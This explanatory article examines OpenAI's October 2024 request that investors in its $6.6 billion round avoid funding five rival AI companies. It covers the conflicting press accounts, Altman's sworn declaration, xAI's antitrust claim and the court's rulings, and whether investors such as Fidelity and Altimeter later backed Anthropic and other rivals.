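# OpenAI's 2024 request that its investors not fund rival AI companies

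## What did OpenAI ask of its investors, and why?

On 2 October 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, closed a $6.6 billion funding round. The same day, news organisations reported that it had asked the round's investors not to invest in competing AI companies. Reuters named five: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity and Glean. The request drew attention because companies that build large AI models need enormous amounts of outside money, and OpenAI seemed to be using its popularity with investors to make that money harder for others to get. OpenAI declined to comment, and most of what outsiders know about the request comes from unnamed sources whose accounts differ.

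The October 2024 round valued OpenAI at $157 billion post-money, that is, including the new cash. *Generative AI Digest* (Johnston, 2024), a review for S&P Global Market Intelligence, gives this valuation and calls the round the largest venture capital deal up to then. Joshua Kushner's venture firm, Thrive Capital, led with $1.3 billion, and Microsoft added about $750 million to the $13 billion it had already invested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in funds at $157-billion valuation* (2024). Nvidia, SoftBank, Fidelity, Tiger Global and the Emirati fund MGX also took part.

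OpenAI was in a strong position in these talks, but its investors also won concessions. Thrive got an option to invest another $1 billion at the same valuation, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024). The option depended on OpenAI reaching an undisclosed revenue goal, according to Reuters reporting cited in ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*. A source also told Reuters that some investors could renegotiate or take their money back if OpenAI did not finish certain changes to its corporate structure within two years.

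### Late-stage funding and the norm against backing rivals

A start-up usually raises money in rounds. In each round it sells a stake at an agreed price to investors such as venture capital firms, which pool other people's money and invest it in young private companies. In later rounds, the company has revenue and the sums are large, so mutual funds, state-owned funds and big corporations also invest. One firm, the lead investor, commits a large share of the money and usually negotiates the terms with the company. The other investors mostly either accept those terms or don't invest.

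The company also decides each investor's allocation, which is how much of the round that investor may buy. In an ordinary round this matters little. But when investors want to buy far more than the company is selling, the company has to turn some away or give them less than they asked for, so it can use allocations to bargain.

A private company does not have to publish its accounts, so its larger investors often negotiate information rights, which let them see confidential financial and business information. An investor with a board seat learns more, including product plans and when the company will next need money. If the same firm also owns part of the closest competitor, each company has reason to worry about what the other might learn through their shared investor.

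For a long time venture firms backed only one company in each new category. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a New York Times story from 2026, describes how they took a big stake early, joined the board and gave advice. Accel Partners owned 11.4 percent of Facebook when it went public, and Benchmark owned 11 percent of Uber. Both had a partner on the board. Reuters's *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (Tong, Cai and Hu, 2024) cites reputational risk as the reason most venture investors avoid direct competitors of companies they have already invested in. Founders may not bring good companies to a firm they suspect of backing rivals. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (February 2026) described backing rivals as something start-up investors had once considered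 taboo.

The norm fits late-stage investing much less well. Thrive, the lead investor, put in $1.3 billion, which corresponds to roughly 0.8 percent of OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. An investor with less than 1 percent and no board seat has little influence and perhaps not much inside knowledge, but has a strong reason to own a little of every plausible winner. Tong and colleagues cite SoftBank and Fidelity as late-stage investors that spread their bets, and note that Fidelity already owned stakes in both OpenAI and xAI. The venture firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz had also backed both.

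### What the reports said

The Financial Times reported the request on 2 October, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Asks Investors Not To Back Rival Startups* (2024) published extracts the same day. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, reproduced a longer passage. Reuters followed within hours, crediting the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal with being first to name some of the companies. The Information, a technology news site, published its own account by Kate Clark.

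| Report | Sources | Rivals named | How firm the request was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, via OODA Loop | Three people with knowledge of the discussions | Anthropic and xAI, as examples | OpenAI made clear that it expected exclusivity |
| Reuters, by Tong and colleagues | Unnamed sources, number not given | Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity, Glean | Not legally binding; past investors and their existing investments exempt |
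| The Information | Two people with direct knowledge | The same, without Glean | No contractual duty and no penalty, according to one of the two |

The three accounts agree that OpenAI asked investors in this round not to fund named rivals. This is fairly good evidence that the request happened, although some of the unnamed sources may have spoken to more than one newsroom. Only Reuters lists Glean among the rivals, so its inclusion is less certain than that of the other four. OpenAI, Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence declined to comment to Reuters. Anthropic and Glean did not immediately respond, and Reuters could not reach xAI.

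Reports differ on how much pressure OpenAI applied. One person with knowledge of the deal told the Financial Times that, because so many investors wanted to buy, OpenAI offered allocations but asked for meaningful involvement in return, "so you can't commit to our competitors". That sounds like a condition, whereas Reuters and The Information describe a request that was not legally binding.

These accounts may well both be right. A company that chooses its investors can favour those who agree not to fund rivals, even without a contract. Investors then face the most pressure before the round closes. Once they have their stakes, the company can only express displeasure or give them a smaller allocation next time. It is unclear from the sources whether OpenAI turned anyone away for refusing. Altman, its chief executive, later denied under oath that he had made investing conditional on staying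 out of xAI, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous online dossier on the lawsuit.

Secondhand coverage tended to describe the request more strongly. ITPro reported in its headline that OpenAI was stopping investors from funding rivals, and Johnston wrote of an exclusivity "demand" and a "stipulation". Nothing in the first-hand reporting supports "stopping". One investor who had put in a large sum told The Information that an objection from OpenAI would not by itself be enough to prevent an investment in a rival. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Closes Its Latest Funding Round with One Major Request* noted that the Financial Times considered it an open question whether investors would agree to exclusivity.

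Reuters' wording also leaves the scope of the exemption for past investors unclear. If the exemption covered those investors entirely, the request did not apply to Microsoft or any other earlier backer that bought again in October. If it covered only the stakes they already held, the request applied to their new purchases.

Tong and colleagues say that companies commonly expect this kind of loyalty from investors, but that listing the rivals is unusual. Ordinarily, the investor judges what counts as a direct competitor, and can judge leniently. With a list, the company decides instead, and can include firms that the investor might not have considered rivals. The list may not have been written down, since Reuters says only that the names came up in OpenAI's conversation with investors.

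Uber, the ride-hailing company, had made similar demands of its investors in the 2010s and got its way. An unnamed venture capitalist told the Financial Times, in a remark that Futurism repeated, that a company that "holds all the cards" can force people to act unnaturally.

### The five companies

Three of the five were building large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and all three had founders who came from OpenAI. The other two sold products that use such models.

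- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, makes the Claude models and in October 2024 released versions that could operate a computer. Fortune (2024) described it that month as a landing pad for key figures from OpenAI, so it was competing for people as well as for customers.
- xAI belonged to Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who was by then suing it. Earlier in 2024 it had raised $6 billion, the record venture deal that OpenAI's round broke, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI raises record $6.6 billion as investors back its AI dominance*.
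- Safe Superintelligence was the new laboratory of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had taken part in the brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023 and left the following May. It had already raised about $1 billion on the promise of going straight for AI far more capable than people.
- Perplexity ran a search service that answers questions in conversation, which is also a large part of what people use ChatGPT for. At about the time of the request it was reportedly in talks to raise some $500 million at a valuation of $8 billion.
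- Glean sold search software to companies, whose employees use it to find things in their own firm's documents and messages. OpenAI wanted the same corporate customers.

Tong and colleagues infer from the inclusion of Perplexity and Glean that OpenAI planned to sell more of its own tools to businesses and consumers. Those sales could help it reach its projected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. The reporters' inference seems reasonable, because a company worried mainly about rival model-builders would have little reason to include Glean, an enterprise search firm.

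Johnston instead argues that the list was so short because many specialist start-ups had already dropped out of the race to build general-purpose models. That is partly right, since Inflection and Character.ai had both dropped out. But Mistral, the French model developer, was still releasing new models that month and is not on the list. Google and Meta are not on it either, which is less surprising because neither depends on venture funding.

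Google's omission suggests the request's purpose. Google was as serious a competitor as any of the five, but the request could not slow it down, because it could only hurt companies that had to raise money. The Financial Times noted that exclusive relationships with investors restrict rivals' access to capital and partnerships. Several of the five had just raised very large sums or were trying to. OpenAI also needed capital, because it expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024.

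Protecting confidential information is the more respectable motive, and it may have been a real one. It explains why OpenAI would not want a firm that sees its plans to be close to Anthropic too. But OpenAI made the request to everyone in the round, including investors who would see very little, and a wish to keep money away from rivals seems to explain that better. Johnston also compares the request with OpenAI's charter, which promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) first, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The request did not break that promise, because the situation the charter describes had not arisen. Still, at least two of the companies OpenAI asked investors not to fund presented themselves as safety-conscious projects.

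### Earlier versions of the idea

Altman had been thinking about something like this for at least two years. Heath (2026) reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that thousands of pages of evidence from Musk's suit were unsealed in January 2026. They include messages exchanged in October 2022, which Heath (2026) quotes at some length in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

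Sutskever and Altman were discussing Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded Inflection, another AI laboratory. Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was an early backer of OpenAI and at that point sat on its board. Sutskever wrote that he felt betrayed. Altman was more forgiving. He said Hoffman had supported OpenAI when nobody else would and had helped secure the first deal with Microsoft, and he saw starting Inflection as a careless decision by someone who liked status. Altman added that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to invest in competitors, and that "only a select few companies ever get to do that".

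Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in the same exchange. He was about to meet Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and planned to ask whether Collison would like to take part in a tender, in which existing shareholders sell some of their shares. The offer would be made "under the condition of not investing in AGI/big model competitors". Heath does not report Collison's answer.

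Heath describes these messages as OpenAI's leaders considering a ban on investors backing competing labs. That fits Brockman's wording better than Altman's, because Brockman described a condition of investing and Altman a non-binding promise. The reports of October 2024 differ in much the same way. Altman judged that OpenAI had this kind of leverage before it released ChatGPT, the product that made it famous, in November 2022.

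In 2022 the worry was about companies building large models, and OpenAI's board took a similar view of its own members' interests. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that by April 2023 the board had decided that close involvement with a company training its own advanced language models was too great a conflict. Altman nevertheless suggested that month that another director, Adam D'Angelo, should leave. D'Angelo's company ran Poe, an app that offered other companies' models, and trained none of its own. Toner said she later learned that Altman disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a competitor. Toner is not a neutral witness, since she helped to dismiss Altman that November, and this last detail is second-hand. If that detail is accurate, Altman already saw a company that only sold applications as a problem about eighteen months before Perplexity and Glean appeared on the list.

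At least one investor seems to have received permission to back both OpenAI and a rival. Sound Ventures, the firm of the talent manager Guy Oseary, already owned a stake in OpenAI when Anthropic pitched to it in about 2023. According to one unnamed person in the New York Times story, the firm asked both Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for permission to invest in the two companies, and both agreed. Nothing in the story suggests that a contract required the firm to ask. It may have asked out of courtesy, since the old norm allowed investors to seek approval privately.

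## Was the request a condition of investing, and what did the court decide?

Accounts of the request tend to mix up three claims. The harshest is that OpenAI would sell shares only to investors who promised not to invest in rival companies. A milder one is that OpenAI asked investors not to invest in rivals but didn't penalize those who refused. The third comes from Altman, who said under oath in February 2025 that some investors who received confidential information would stop receiving it if they made non-passive investments in competitors. Non-passive investments are, broadly, stakes that bring influence or inside information.

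| Version | Main support | What an investor in a rival would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of investing | Musk and xAI's court filings; less clearly, a source in the Financial Times | Its place in the round |
| Request without a penalty | The Information; Reuters, which called the request not legally binding | Perhaps OpenAI's goodwill |
| Limit on information rights | Altman's declaration | Access to OpenAI's confidential information |

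Altman's version and the Reuters report can both be true, because OpenAI could have asked everyone in the round to avoid its rivals and also warned investors with information rights that they might lose those rights. Altman's version is harder to reconcile with the account of the person who told The Information that there was no penalty, because a large investor in a private company would surely miss seeing its confidential accounts. But that person may have had no information rights, or may have meant only the general request.

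The request can't have been both non-binding, as reported, and a strict condition of investing, unless OpenAI set different terms for different investors. A strict condition would be consistent with the limit on information rights, which would have been a way to enforce it, but Altman denied that there was any such condition.

### Altman's declaration

xAI itself prompted the declaration. At a hearing in early February 2025, on a request by Musk and xAI for an injunction, xAI's side pressed for a statement from Altman, and OpenAI then submitted one. Foretek (2025), in *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'*, reported it on 6 February. A month later the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, quoted its main paragraphs in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

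Altman denied telling any investor in the October 2024 round that they could invest only if they gave up investing in competitors, including xAI. He added, "nor to my knowledge did anyone else at OpenAI", which is a weaker denial because a colleague could have done so without his knowing.

Altman then said that OpenAI did restrict certain investors who were to have continuing access to confidential information. They were told that OpenAI would have to end that access if they took a non-passive stake in a competitor. He said this was necessary to prevent misuse of sensitive information, and that he understood it to be standard in the industry.

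Altman did not say in his declaration whether OpenAI had asked investors, as a favour, not to fund rivals, or whether it gave larger allocations to those who agreed. The declaration could still be true if OpenAI had asked this of every investor in the round. Altman was answering Musk and xAI's accusation that OpenAI had imposed a condition, so these omissions weren't necessarily evasive. But his declaration doesn't rule out the kind of "soft promise" he had described in October 2022.

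Gonzalez Rogers paraphrased Altman's text loosely, writing that access to the information depended on investors agreeing not to invest in any competitor. Altman's wording covers only non-passive investments, so a fund with a small stake in xAI and no board seat would presumably keep its access. Some later press accounts wrongly treat the declaration as a denial about future rounds, when it covers only the October 2024 round.

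Altman had an interest in the outcome of the case, but lying would have been risky because any investor in the round could have contradicted him. xAI found none willing to give a sworn statement, although those who hoped to buy more OpenAI shares had good reason to keep quiet.

### The antitrust claim

Musk had sued OpenAI in August 2024, mainly over its move away from being a non-profit. Six weeks after the request became public, he amended his complaint, which now had 26 claims, to add xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant. On 29 November the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a defendant until the trial. In *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, their lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), called the request a "Fund No Competitors" edict and alleged that OpenAI, acting with Microsoft, had accepted money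 only from investors who agreed not to fund its competitors.

The claim rests on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints that at least two separate parties have agreed to, so a company acting alone to cut off its rivals' funding does not violate Section 1. A private plaintiff must also show that the restraint caused it an injury of the kind antitrust law is meant to prevent.

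Some agreements among competitors (horizontal agreements) are per se violations, meaning that courts treat them as unreasonable restraints without looking at their effects. Courts normally judge a company's agreements with its suppliers or investors (vertical agreements) under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show with market evidence that the agreement harms competition. Musk and xAI would have a much easier case with a horizontal agreement, so they argued mainly that the edict was a group boycott.

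In a classic group boycott, several competitors jointly press suppliers or customers not to deal with another competitor. In a "hub-and-spoke" boycott, one dominant firm (the hub) presses firms at another level of the supply chain (the spokes) not to deal with its rival. This second kind is a per se violation only if the spokes have also agreed with one another.

Toberoff and Parkkinen argued that the edict was both. They described a classic boycott in which OpenAI and Microsoft were the colluding competitors and the investors were suppliers of capital. They pointed out that Microsoft had invested in the round and was OpenAI's long-term partner. But none of the first-hand press reports describes Microsoft asking anyone to avoid xAI, and buying shares in a company does not amount to joining its boycott.

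The lawyers' hub-and-spoke theory was that the investors had agreed with one another. They reasoned that no investor would give up the chance to back xAI unless the others did too, since otherwise its competitors could back both companies and it could not. They added that taking part in the same round had given the investors an opportunity to collude. The theory seems weak, because OpenAI's shares were in such demand that an investor might well have given up xAI to get them, whatever the others did. The first-hand reports also don't mention investors discussing the request among themselves.

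An agreement between OpenAI and a single investor is much easier to find. If an investor took an allocation on the understanding that it would not invest in xAI, that would be an agreement even if nobody wrote it down. The limit on information rights would be another if investors accepted it. But both would be vertical agreements, so xAI would have to show harm to competition.

Toberoff and Parkkinen asserted that OpenAI and Microsoft together controlled nearly 70 percent of the generative AI market. They argued that a competitor needs billions of dollars to enter that market, and that depriving xAI of capital would leave customers with fewer choices. As evidence of injury, they offered Musk's sworn statement that at least one major investor in the October 2024 round had since declined to invest in xAI.

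OpenAI and Microsoft replied that they had no unlawful agreement and that the market for AI funding remained robust, according to Law360's *Altman, Microsoft Downplay Market Power In Musk Injunction Move* (2024). OpenAI also defended preferring loyal investors. It argued that experienced venture firms are more useful to a new business if they can see its proprietary information, but that a firm also closely involved with a competitor could misuse that information. This is a fair defence of the limit on information rights, but a weaker defence of asking every investor in the round not to fund rivals.

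### The antitrust agencies' filing

The two federal antitrust agencies, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) on 10 January 2025. Most of it concerns another part of the case, the overlap between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft, but its last part addresses the alleged edict. The agencies took no position on the facts and explained only how a court should analyse group boycotts.

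Some of what the agencies wrote helped xAI. They said that an agreement can be tacit, and that a court may infer one when a firm invites others to join a boycott and they act accordingly. So the claim could survive even if the request was not legally binding. The agencies added that a group boycott is no less illegal because its victim can find what it needs elsewhere, which weakened OpenAI's point about a robust funding market. But they also confirmed that per se liability requires a horizontal element, for which xAI had the least evidence.

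Republican and Democratic appointees supported the filing. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected only to a passage on a different statute, and Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican on the Federal Trade Commission, joined him. Ferguson described the filing as "supporting Elon Musk", which is stronger than anything in the filing.

### The order of 4 March 2025

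To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win at trial and probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Gonzalez Rogers found that xAI had shown neither likely success nor irreparable harm on the investor claim. She refused that injunction and the three others Musk's side asked for.

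Judge Gonzalez Rogers first removed Musk from the investor claim, because he is not xAI and had shown no antitrust injury of his own. xAI's proof of the edict was three news articles, from the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. Newspaper articles are hearsay because they relay statements that people made outside court, where the other side could not cross-examine them. A judge may consider hearsay at this early stage, but Gonzalez Rogers gave the articles little weight. She remarked that xAI had admitted it could not supply a declaration from even one investor, despite Musk's influence.

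xAI did file some declarations with its reply, which she disregarded as too late. One asserted that it was "common knowledge" among investors that OpenAI had made the promise a condition of any allocation. In another, xAI's chief financial officer said that one institutional investor had told him of the edict, and that a venture investor in OpenAI had told him it would not invest in xAI because of it.

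The finance chief's statement is the most specific evidence in the order that the request cost a rival money. But it is a second-hand account from an officer of one of the plaintiffs, and the order does not identify the investors. Even if accurate, it does little to show which version is right, because the investors could have turned xAI down over a strict condition, an informal request or the fear of losing access to information.

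Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a boycott and no direct evidence of any other horizontal agreement. She also found that xAI had failed to rebut OpenAI's business justification. Musk's side made a fallback argument under the rule of reason, but she wrote that it had "woefully failed" to present evidence for that argument.

She held that one investor's decision was not enough to show irreparable harm. xAI had not denied raising more than $11 billion, including from some of OpenAI's investors, but that total is weaker evidence than it appears because it presumably includes the $6 billion xAI had raised before the request. Her reasoning does not contradict the agencies' point about finding money elsewhere, because they were discussing whether a boycott is illegal, while she was deciding whether xAI needed protection before a trial.

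In her order, Gonzalez Rogers took "no position on the ultimate issue of fact" and said it was debatable who would win. She did not find that Altman's account was true or that the request was lawful.

### The case after the order

In the same order, she offered an early trial on OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, on the condition that the less central claims wait. In April 2025 she scheduled that trial for March 2026 and put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). The trial began in late April 2026. By then Musk had dropped his fraud claims, and only two of the original 26 claims went to the jury (Fortune, 2026).

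On 18 May, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors applied a three-year limit without ruling on the merits, and that the judge agreed. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The verdict did not cover the request to investors. That claim is very unlikely to fail for being late, since xAI brought it within about six weeks of the October 2024 round. The trial may still have weakened it. Under the rule of reason, xAI would have to show that the request harmed competition in AI, and Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, noted that the jury had heard a great deal of testimony about how intense that competition is. Gonzalez Rogers said one takeaway was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

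The antitrust claims became active again that summer. Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate them and every other claim that had not reached final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). On 10 July, Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims. They thought it unclear whether the claims would get far, given the judge's scepticism and Microsoft's defence at the trial. No settlement or ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

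## Did other investors comply?

Several of the largest investors did not comply. Fidelity invested in Anthropic five months after OpenAI's October 2024 round and Altimeter Capital did so within a year. Microsoft and Nvidia also took stakes. A few firms did not invest in rivals, but it is hard to tell whether the request was the reason.

Clark, in The Information, thought it reasonable for a company to ask its venture backers not to fund its biggest competitors, since investors had once normally avoided backing rivals. A venture capitalist was more critical, telling the Financial Times that OpenAI could force people to act unnaturally. Clark also doubted that every backer would obey, and had some evidence, since a large investor had said that OpenAI's objection alone would not stop a deal.

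OpenAI was also asking some investors to stop funding rivals they already backed. When xAI raised $6 billion earlier in 2024, Natasha Mascarenhas of The Information noted that Sequoia was investing even though it already owned OpenAI shares, which it had bought from other shareholders at a $20 billion valuation. Mascarenhas compared backing both companies to buying an index fund of technology stocks. Fidelity also owned stakes in both before the request.

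### Money for the five companies

If the request had cut off capital, Anthropic should have been hurt most, because it needed more money than any other company on the list except perhaps xAI. The table compares Anthropic's funding since October 2024 with the investors publicly named in OpenAI's round. Those names come mainly from ABC News' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding*, which lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Thrive, Khosla Ventures, Altimeter, Fidelity, MGX, ARK Invest and Tiger Global. Most of the Anthropic figures come from a Reuters summary, KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Anthropic (2026) announced the May 2026 round, and the business news site Verdict listed Fidelity among the participants. The last row combines the two sales of new shares that Anthropic (2026) reported when its stock market listing closed.

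| Date | New money for Anthropic | Valuation | Named October 2024 investors taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Fidelity |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Fidelity, Altimeter |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Altimeter (expected, according to Bloomberg) |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Fidelity |
| November 2026, listing | $117.6 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Microsoft, Nvidia |

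Anthropic raised $111.5 billion in the four private rounds alone, about seventeen times what OpenAI raised in October 2024. It also had backers the request did not cover. Amazon, which was not among the named investors in OpenAI's round, has invested at least $13 billion, and Google has committed up to $40 billion.

None of this rules out a smaller effect. Anthropic might have raised money sooner, or on better terms, without OpenAI's request. Of the investors named in OpenAI's round, only Fidelity appears in Anthropic's March 2025 round, and Altimeter invested six months later. The request may have held some firms back for a while, or they may have found Anthropic more attractive once its sales grew quickly.

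The other four companies raised money too. In December 2024, less than three months after the request, xAI announced another $6 billion from investors including Fidelity, MGX and Nvidia, all of which had just invested in OpenAI. Perplexity raised $500 million that month at a $9 billion valuation, close to the terms it had been negotiating when the request became public. Safe Superintelligence raised about $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, and a source told Reuters that Nvidia had taken part. Glean said in June 2025 that Khosla Ventures and Altimeter had joined its $150 million round at a $7.2 billion valuation.

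At least four of the five companies on the list later raised money from investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round. Glean is weaker evidence that investors ignored the request, because only Reuters reported that it was on the list and Altimeter had backed it before.

### Counting the dual investors

TechCrunch found in February 2026 that at least a dozen of OpenAI's investors had joined Anthropic's $30 billion round. In June, WIRED counted about 90 investors with stakes in both companies, or 42 percent of OpenAI's total, using data from PitchBook, which tracks private investment. In September, a New York Times story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer put the number at 95 or more, also using PitchBook data.

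PitchBook listed roughly 230 investors in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic at the time of the September count, so the overlap was about 41 percent of OpenAI's investors and 32 percent of Anthropic's. The June and September figures are close, but they come from the same database, so the September figure does little to confirm the June one.

Not all 95 investors can be counted as having refused OpenAI's request, which went only to investors in its October 2024 round. An investor that bought OpenAI shares in 2021 and sat out that round may never have received the request, and one that first bought in 2025 certainly did not receive it then. PitchBook's list also includes firms that bought shares from employees or early investors on the secondary market, as Destiny100 did with both companies. Such purchases give the company no new capital, so they hardly undermine an attempt to keep capital from rivals.

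Sequoia has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it may not have defied OpenAI's request. Bloomberg cited it as a leading example of venture firms breaking the taboo against backing rival companies when it was about to join Anthropic's February 2026 round, and it later helped lead the next round. But Sequoia first invested in OpenAI in 2021, and ABC News did not name it among the October 2024 investors. If it stayed out of that round, or if the exemption for past investors covered it, then it broke the taboo without refusing anything OpenAI had asked of it. The same caution applies to Coatue and Founders Fund, which also have stakes in both companies.

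Fidelity, Altimeter, MGX, Microsoft and Nvidia all took part in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round and later put new money into a rival named in its request, but they are very different kinds of investor.

Fidelity is an asset manager that buys small stakes in many companies on behalf of savers, and nobody expected it to back only one AI laboratory. Microsoft and Nvidia sell computing power or chips to the companies they invest in, so they have a commercial reason to want several large customers. In November 2026, both bought Anthropic stock in a private sale alongside its IPO. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) described these shares as non-voting, which makes them look more like the passive stakes that Altman's declaration seemed to allow. Microsoft may have been exempt anyway, as an earlier backer of OpenAI.

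Altimeter, an investment firm that makes large, concentrated bets, is the most informative case. It had once called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, and unnamed people told the Los Angeles Times that it put at least $250 million into the October 2024 round. Eleven months later it invested in Anthropic, and in May 2026 it was one of four firms leading Anthropic's $65 billion round, with its founder, Brad Gerstner, publicly praising Claude. Lead investors usually see a good deal of confidential information, so this deal ought to have put at risk any information rights Altimeter had at OpenAI. It is unclear whether Altimeter had such rights or lost them.

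OpenAI does not seem to have shut out every investor that backed a rival. In November 2026 it accepted more money from MGX, nearly two years after xAI had named MGX as an investor. By then OpenAI was less able to be selective. It had raised $11 billion of a planned $30 billion or less, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.5 trillion it had wanted, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Altman said the same month that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. That may be true of the overall market, but a company that accepts a lower valuation than it wanted can't easily insist that its investors avoid rivals.

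### Firms that stayed with one side

Khosla Ventures took part in the October 2024 round and appears not to have invested in Anthropic. But it did invest in Glean, so if Reuters had the list of rivals right, Khosla did not fully follow the request. Thrive, which led the round, also did not invest in Anthropic. The most direct claim so far that anyone complied comes from xAI's finance chief, who told the court that one unnamed venture investor had turned xAI down because of the request.

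Menlo Ventures, by contrast, concentrated on Anthropic. In 2024 it put $750 million into the company through a special purpose vehicle, a fund that pools money from several investors to buy shares in one company. Menlo was not an OpenAI backer, so its behaviour is not evidence about compliance, though it is sometimes compared with Khosla as an example of old-fashioned loyalty. Its case does show that a firm can have good reasons to stay with one side without being asked. Menlo had already committed far more than a venture firm of its size would normally invest in one company, and a stake in OpenAI would have complicated its relationship with Anthropic for comparatively little gain.

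Some investors also stayed out of Anthropic because they did not believe in the company. Anjney Midha, an Anthropic investor, said on a podcast that more than 20 firms had rejected its pitch in the early days. A firm that had already declined could honour OpenAI's request without giving anything up, and outsiders could not distinguish its lack of interest from compliance.

### Loyalty or a stake in both

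The case for exclusivity is strongest when an investor is deeply involved in a company. Spark Capital led a funding round for Anthropic in 2023, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board. A director can't forget one company's plans when advising a competitor, so even an honest investor would have trouble serving both. An investor with most of its money in one company will also work hard to help that company win, while one with stakes in both may not care much which wins.

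Supporters of holding both can reply that most late-stage investors own too little of a company to be involved like this. Giving up Anthropic would protect few secrets and leave these investors badly exposed if OpenAI turned out to be the wrong choice. Karan Mehandru of the venture firm Madrona told the New York Times that few large funds want to say they "missed both" companies.

The index-fund comparison only partly supports this argument. It fits Fidelity fairly well but Altimeter rather poorly, because a venture firm that leads a round gets private briefings and influence over the company, while someone who owns an index fund gets neither.

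Exclusivity was also difficult because of how much money the companies needed. Before going public, Facebook raised $2.4 billion and Uber about $20 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion. Few institutions can invest enough to matter at that scale, and the two companies needed many of the same ones. If each investor could have backed only one company, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had trouble filling their rounds.

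This seems to me to have weakened the norm most, but it doesn't make the original worry foolish. Sound Ventures already held a stake in OpenAI when it got permission from both companies' chief executives to invest in Anthropic too, which was a sensible compromise. Requiring permission lets a company refuse only the investments where the investor will learn a lot. OpenAI's request didn't make that distinction, but the limit on information rights that Altman described did.

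### The cost of staying out of Anthropic

Complying fully turned out to be expensive for an investor. Suppose a firm invested $100 million in OpenAI in October 2024 and, because of the request, turned down a chance to invest another $100 million in Anthropic in March 2025.

OpenAI's valuation rose about eightfold, from $157 billion to $1.25 trillion, by November 2026. Anthropic's rose about 24-fold, from $61.5 billion to about $1.5 trillion at its listing price of $83 a share. The $1.5 trillion figure is fully diluted, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), meaning that it includes stock options and other claims that could become shares. Private rounds are usually priced that way, so it is the right figure to compare. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the shares closed their first day 17 percent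 higher, at just over $97. Yet Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a lower total, presumably because it counts fewer shares.

Both multiples differ from what an investor earned, because selling new shares raises a company's valuation by adding cash and leaves earlier shareholders owning a smaller part of it. If a company worth $90 billion sells $10 billion of new shares, its valuation becomes $100 billion, but its existing shareholders are no richer.

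Anthropic did this four times after March 2025, selling between about 7 and 8 percent of the company each time. An investor from March 2025 that bought no more would have kept roughly 74 percent of its original percentage stake:

0.929 × 0.921 × 0.933 × 0.922 ≈ 0.74

That brings the return down from 24 times to about 18, and shares issued to employees and others would lower it further. On this rough estimate, the forgone $100 million would have become about $1.8 billion on paper. The $100 million in OpenAI became at most $800 million, and actually less because OpenAI also issued many new shares. Further dilution at Anthropic would have to more than halve the return before the two investments were worth the same.

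At least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more on Anthropic, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*.

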